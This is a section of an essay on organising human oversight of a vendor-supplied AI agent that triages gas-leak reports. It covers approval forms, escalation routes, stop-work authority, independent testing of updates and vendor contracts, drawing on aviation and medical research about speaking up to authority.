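Waiting for approval can slow an urgent response, as it did at Cerro Grande, and paperwork can encourage people to avoid the process. If the gas company's form took twenty minutes and the operator had to complete it for each of eight false alarms a day, the paperwork would take two hours and forty minutes, and operators would soon start calling the engineer without filling in the form.

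One approval should therefore cover every alarm with the same cause until the expiry time. The operator would still have to check that each new alarm fits the approved description, which takes a dispatcher a minute or two. An alarm with three full-step errors would not fit, so the agent would have to stop.

Aviation experience suggests that speed affects whether people use a formal process. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team describes a practice in which a mechanic who can't complete a task stops work and contacts the airline's 24-hour engineering support group. The engineers provide a solution before work continues and update future documents to match. The team observes that mechanics follow this process partly because the fix and its paperwork arrive fairly quickly, though this observation covers only one practice and isn't based on a comparison with slower airlines.

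The task force also lists reasons mechanics may not report a faulty instruction even where a process exists. Some have seen earlier suggestions ignored, and some worry that colleagues will regard them as troublemakers who slow the work down. Others have found a workaround and don't realise it may be inappropriate. A faster form would not solve these problems, so the gas company would also have to tell operators what happened to their reports and change the procedure when the operators were right.

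A small deployer can't afford a support group like a large airline's, but it can pay a few trained managers to take turns on call. It can also match the review to the size of the change. The eCFR guidance suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The deployer should decide in advance which changes count as minor, because an engineer who wants a quick answer has reason to call most changes minor and a tired operator has reason to agree. A six-hour change to a suspension limit might qualify for the checklist review, but a permanent change should not.

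The forms and recordings would show how long approval takes and how often operators act before getting it. If operators often act early, the gas company should first look for delays in its own process, such as an approver who doesn't answer at night.

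## Escalation, independent checks and the right to stop

The gas company's form is of little use if the operator won't question the engineer, because the operator can skip it or fill it in with whatever the engineer dictates. A dispatcher who hears that "the engineer says these are only half-steps" may then glance at the four reports and agree. The supervisor then approves a record in which all three opinions come from the engineer.

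### How often people challenge a wrong decision

In the simulation by Violato and colleagues, where a doctor kept failing to insert a breathing tube, all 59 students realised that the patient was in danger. The 21 who never challenged the doctor directly made suggestions or asked questions four times on average, and read out the patient's oxygen level five times, more than the students who did challenge him. The doctor dismissed these hints. An operator who tells the engineer "the count's at four again" may likewise feel that they have objected, while the engineer hears only an update.

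The doctor also told most students that what happened was ultimately his responsibility. All 21 who didn't challenge him heard this, and some then almost stopped taking part. But 28 of the 38 who challenged him did so after hearing it, and some of them replied that they were responsible for the patient too. The remark therefore can't fully explain why the other 21 didn't challenge him.

Trainee doctors did no better. In *Power and conflict*, Hayter, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave 34 trainees four chances to challenge a senior anaesthetist's clearly wrong decisions in a simulated emergency. On a scale from 1 to 6, where only the top two levels are direct challenges, the median trainee's best score was 3.0 with a strict senior and 3.5 with an open one, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) found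 that most anaesthesia trainees obeyed an order to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions for religious reasons. Most didn't question the order even in a less hierarchical team.

A friendly engineer may therefore be as hard to contradict as a stern one, though the evidence is mixed. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who encouraged or discouraged them. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), Noort, Reader and Gillespie count it among experiments showing that encouragement makes people more likely to speak up.

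People also hesitate to challenge someone of equal rank. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) tested 71 practising anaesthesiologists. Only a quarter of participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O’Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020). A vendor engineer isn't the operator's boss either, so this may be the closest of these results to the night shift.

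AXA Research Fund's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach?* describes an experiment in which student pilots first decided alone whether to land in conditions of varying danger, then decided again as first officers to a real airline captain who was secretly working with the researchers. According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the students took more risk in highly dangerous conditions after learning that the captain had chosen to land. The increase was larger among those who found him authoritarian, but had no clear link with how trustworthy they found him. Psych Safety concludes that trust explained nothing, but the reported statistics imply only about 17 participants, too few to rule out a fairly strong link.

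Cockpit recordings show that speaking up is often not enough. Noort and colleagues analysed transcripts from 172 aviation accidents and found that crew members had voiced a concern in all but two. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light and ignored him. An older study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) found that a failure to monitor or challenge followed the last primary error in 19 of 37 accidents. The two results are compatible because Noort and colleagues counted any concern, however mild or late.

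Crews that listened poorly also voiced fewer concerns, but this explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents. The transcripts all come from accidents, so they can't show how often a warning prevented one.

### Whether training helps

Aviation's best-known remedy is the two-challenge rule. The copilot calls out the problem and takes control if the captain hasn't responded properly after two callouts. This lets the copilot act on the captain's failure to respond, without having to judge whether the captain is competent. Flying's *The Human Factor* traces the rule to research and accidents suggesting that about a quarter of copilots would let a subtly incapacitated captain continue a badly unstable approach.

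Graded assertiveness gives people a series of increasingly strong phrases. In the version called CUS, the speaker says that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, and finally that there is a safety issue.

*Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment* is one of the more realistic tests of such training. Researchers randomly assigned 70 nurses to training in CUS and the two-challenge rule or to training in handing over patients. They later staged an encounter on the ward that the nurses believed was real. On a five-point scale of speaking up, nurses trained in CUS and the two-challenge rule averaged 2.00 and the others 1.65, a difference that could be due to chance. Postpartum nurses scored higher with the training (1.97) than without it (1.25), though 1.97 is still low. Labour and delivery nurses showed no such improvement.

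The other trials were no more encouraging. A 50-minute workshop made no significant difference to the 71 anaesthesiologists. Violato and colleagues had half of their students write about how obedience could harm a patient and how they would prevent it, but the exercise had no effect a week later.

*Integrating Virtual Simulation with Course Curriculum to Improve Patient Advocacy* reported that practice on a computer simulation helped 34 students speak up. A larger trial, *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, did not confirm this. In that trial, 18 of 23 students who had used a simulation challenged a doctor three times, compared with 19 of 27 who had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 32 points better, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit. All the students knew the study was about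 speaking up, which probably raised both figures.

In a different simulation months later, only 19 of 34 students challenged the doctor. Many who stayed silent had apparently not noticed his mistakes, although one of the mistakes was retrieving a sterile line from a bin. Assertiveness training can't help someone who hasn't noticed the problem. The gas company's hourly count detects the problem for its operator.

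The largest difference in the trial was between its two schools. At one, 19 of 20 students challenged the doctor in the first simulation, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the first school pointed to an instructor who had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of their course. With only two schools, many other differences could explain the gap, but the effect of such encouragement is worth testing.

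Reviews that combine such studies are slightly more positive. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, reviewed 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence, and that adequate training time was important. O'Donovan and McAuliffe found mixed results across 14 interventions. In one successful intervention, researchers had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up.

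A deployer should therefore train its operators but not depend on the training. The wording of an objection may also help. A report described by Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1998 study in which pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about the other pilot's error. An operator might find it easier to say "someone has to read these four reports before we continue" than "I think you're wrong".

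### What makes people stop work

Stop-work authority is common in dangerous industries. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and concluded that this authority has little effect without a supportive workplace. Workers described fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their own credibility and worries about job security. A written policy did give them something to cite when they stopped work, and support from managers and colleagues made stopping easier.

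*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was routine. In a three-month study of a water utility, Havinga rode along with six repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it back to the schedulers for another crew. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Reasons included needing different tools or a bigger crew, or wanting to avoid cutting off customers' water at dinner time. The workers saw stopping as part of doing the job well, and rarely as a safety decision.

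Stopping was easy because the schedulers expected it and nobody demanded a justification. Operators also said that people took them seriously when they felt unsafe. Stopping was harder when a job was urgent and no other crew was free, and the crew then usually carried on. The gas company has a similar problem. If each of the two hundred reports takes three minutes, its two dispatchers need five hours to clear the queue, even if no new reports arrive. Having two more dispatchers on call would halve that time, and might do more than any written policy to make suspension a real option.

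The utility's crews seldom stopped work because of a checklist. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job beside a railway needed an observer, and the operator had decided to stop without opening the list. Crews ignored items they considered impossible, since the next crew would face the same obstacle if they stopped. An operator who expects the outdated limit to trip on every shift may see just as little point in suspending work.

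Both studies suggest that people stop work more readily when managers respond well. Neither shows that the response predicts how often they stop, because Weber and colleagues collected opinions and Havinga and colleagues studied one company. Testing this would require comparing stop rates and managers' responses across many workplaces. The stop rate alone would also be hard to interpret. Bertolet, interviewed in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, argues that frequent use points to a larger problem in the workplace, but at the water utility frequent stops were a sign that the system worked.

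Bertolet also warns that stop-work authority can shift responsibility onto workers, who shouldn't be given unsafe work in the first place. *Safe To Start* proposes extending stop-work authority to an authority to start work safely, held by everyone in the organisation as well as front-line staff. At the gas company, Tuesday's update could then not go live until someone had tested it and adjusted the hourly check. The company would make the decision during office hours, with more people available and no queue of reports.

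### Designing the escalation route

No trial appears to have compared escalation routes for operators who disagree with a vendor's engineer. The design of these routes therefore has to draw on evidence about speaking up and on past accidents.

A First Air passenger jet crashed in Arctic Canada in 2011 after the first officer had tried to tell the captain to abandon the landing. *The company's two-communication rule in the FOM*, a post on a pilots' forum, appears to quote the accident report. According to that passage, the airline had given first officers no guidance on how to escalate a concern to the point of ordering a go-around or a change of control, so this first officer could only advise the captain.

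The gas company should decide in advance what triggers escalation, so that it doesn't depend on the operator's confidence. It could require the operator to call the supervisor whenever the engineer advises running past a limit, wants to change a setting during an alarm, or hasn't answered a specific concern after two attempts. The operator can then say "I have to ring the supervisor for this" without accusing the engineer of anything. A copilot's last resort is to take control. The operator already has control, so the equivalent is to suspend the agent or leave it suspended.

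The person who decides should be outside the vendor relationship. A manager who chose the vendor, or whose bonus depends on how many reports the agent handles, shares some of the engineer's reasons for keeping it running. A duty safety manager would be a better choice. The shift supervisor could also do it if the company doesn't judge supervisors on the agent's uptime.

That person may know nothing about AI, so the route also needs an independent technical adviser. A consultant who learned the system from the vendor's course and reads the same release notes will probably repeat the engineer's mistake, even if they work for a different employer. The adviser needs evidence that didn't come from the vendor and, unlike the outside firm at Tyler, the freedom to test explanations other than the vendor's.

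The gas company could prepare some of that evidence itself. Suppose it keeps 200 old leak reports whose correct urgency its dispatchers have agreed on, and runs them through a test copy of the agent after each update. At the pilot's error rate, the agent would underrate about one of them. If the new version underrated another 6% by a full step or more, the test would find about 13. The adviser would see this within minutes, without relying on the release notes. The company should not share the reports with the vendor, which might otherwise tune the model to them. Old reports may lack the kind of case that the new version gets wrong, so passing the test wouldn't prove that the agent was safe.

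The agent should stay off or in its reduced mode while the operator waits for an answer. Otherwise, the engineer gets their way whenever nobody picks up. The operator should call the supervisor and the deputy at the same time, because calling them in turn can double the wait. If each answers 80% of calls within ten minutes, and they miss calls for unrelated reasons, the operator will reach at least one of them within ten minutes 96% of the time. The figure could be lower at two in the morning, when both may be asleep, so the company should test the route with unannounced calls at night.

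### Contracts, staffing and handover

The contract should specify that vendor engineers can advise operators but can't instruct them, and can't change a live setting without approval from a named employee of the deployer. The same terms should cover consultants working for the vendor. Operators on every shift need to know these terms, because they can't use a clause they haven't heard of. Software permissions should block unapproved changes, since a written policy alone didn't stop one Australian device representative from nudging surgeons.

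Under an uptime target, a vendor can be penalized for a precautionary suspension. If the vendor promises that the agent will be available 99.5% of the time, it can be off for only 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A suspension from two until eight in the morning would break that promise, and the engineer on the phone may know it. The contract should not count suspensions that the deployer orders under its safety rules as downtime. The deployer should decide which suspensions qualify, because the vendor would have a reason to classify its own breakdowns as precautions.

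The contract could also set a deadline for the vendor to report serious faults. This is probably better than paying the vendor for prompt reports, because a deployer that pays per report may get many trivial ones.

Operators also need protection. A deployer can promise not to discipline anyone for suspending operations in good faith, and unions can bargain over how that works in practice. The USW, a North American steelworkers' union, has published a guide to negotiating effective stop-work processes in many industries (USW, 2022).

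The deployer also needs at least two employees who can read the agent's logs, run the reference reports and restore an earlier version, because one person will sometimes be unavailable and may leave. These employees would make the deployer less dependent on the vendor, and could tell an operator when the engineer is right.

In-house staff should take over before the engineer leaves. If the gas company's engineer is on a 45-day placement like those AWS plans, only ten days remain after the five weeks that have passed. During that time, operators should call the in-house staff first, while the engineer listens and steps in only if necessary. The company could also plant a fault in the test copy to see whether its staff can find it without help, which a training certificate or a folder of runbooks wouldn't show. If they can't find it, the company should extend the placement or give the agent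 less to do.

### Too much challenge and too little expertise

A habit of challenging engineers could lead operators to reject good advice. The training trials can't rule this out, because they tested people on mistakes or danger signs and didn't check whether the training also made them resist sound instructions.

Operators can reduce this risk by deciding, before they hear the engineer's answer, what would change their minds. The gas company's operator might agree to seek approval to continue if a dispatcher finds that all four disagreements are smaller than a full step. Once the dispatcher confirms this, the operator has no reason to keep arguing. Under the two-challenge rule, the challenges also end when the captain responds properly.

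The company can check whether training has made operators better at judging advice or just more likely to reject it. Whenever a vendor engineer's advice conflicts with a written procedure, the company should record whether the operator accepted the advice and whether it later proved correct. If training raises rejections of wrong advice from 20% to 60% while rejections of correct advice rise from 5% to 8%, operators have learned to tell the two apart. If both rates rise to 50%, they are just rejecting more advice of both kinds. Collecting enough wrong advice for a reliable comparison may take years, so the company should add simulated calls that include both correct and wrong advice.

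Advice to stop needs less scrutiny than advice to continue. If the engineer warns that the new version is dangerous, the operator can suspend the agent first and check the warning afterwards. NASA's managers did the reverse before the *Challenger* launch, when they challenged engineers' advice not to launch. Stopping can also be dangerous if the human desk can't handle the work, so a supervisor should still review the decision promptly.

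Small deployers may have no independent expert or anyone else outside the vendor relationship to consult. In a firm of six people, the owner probably chose the vendor and also takes calls at night. Several small firms could share an adviser, but if they all use the same product, a faulty update could set off alarms at all of them on the same night. The adviser should therefore be able to warn them all at once, and each firm still needs a safe default for when the adviser is busy.

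A rule that nobody can waive by phone suits these firms better than a long chain of approvals. The agent stops at the limit and stays off, or in a reduced mode, until someone has checked the evidence during office hours. The rule is easy to write but causes needless suspensions, and with eight false alarms a day it would be unworkable. The firm should therefore also negotiate for notice of updates, time to run its reference reports before an update goes live, and the right to return to the previous version. The firm does not need to employ an AI specialist for any of this, but somebody has to set up the test.

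Some small firms won't be able to operate for even one night without the agent. If they also can't check what the vendor tells them, they should have a person review the agent's safety decisions, or not use it for those decisions.
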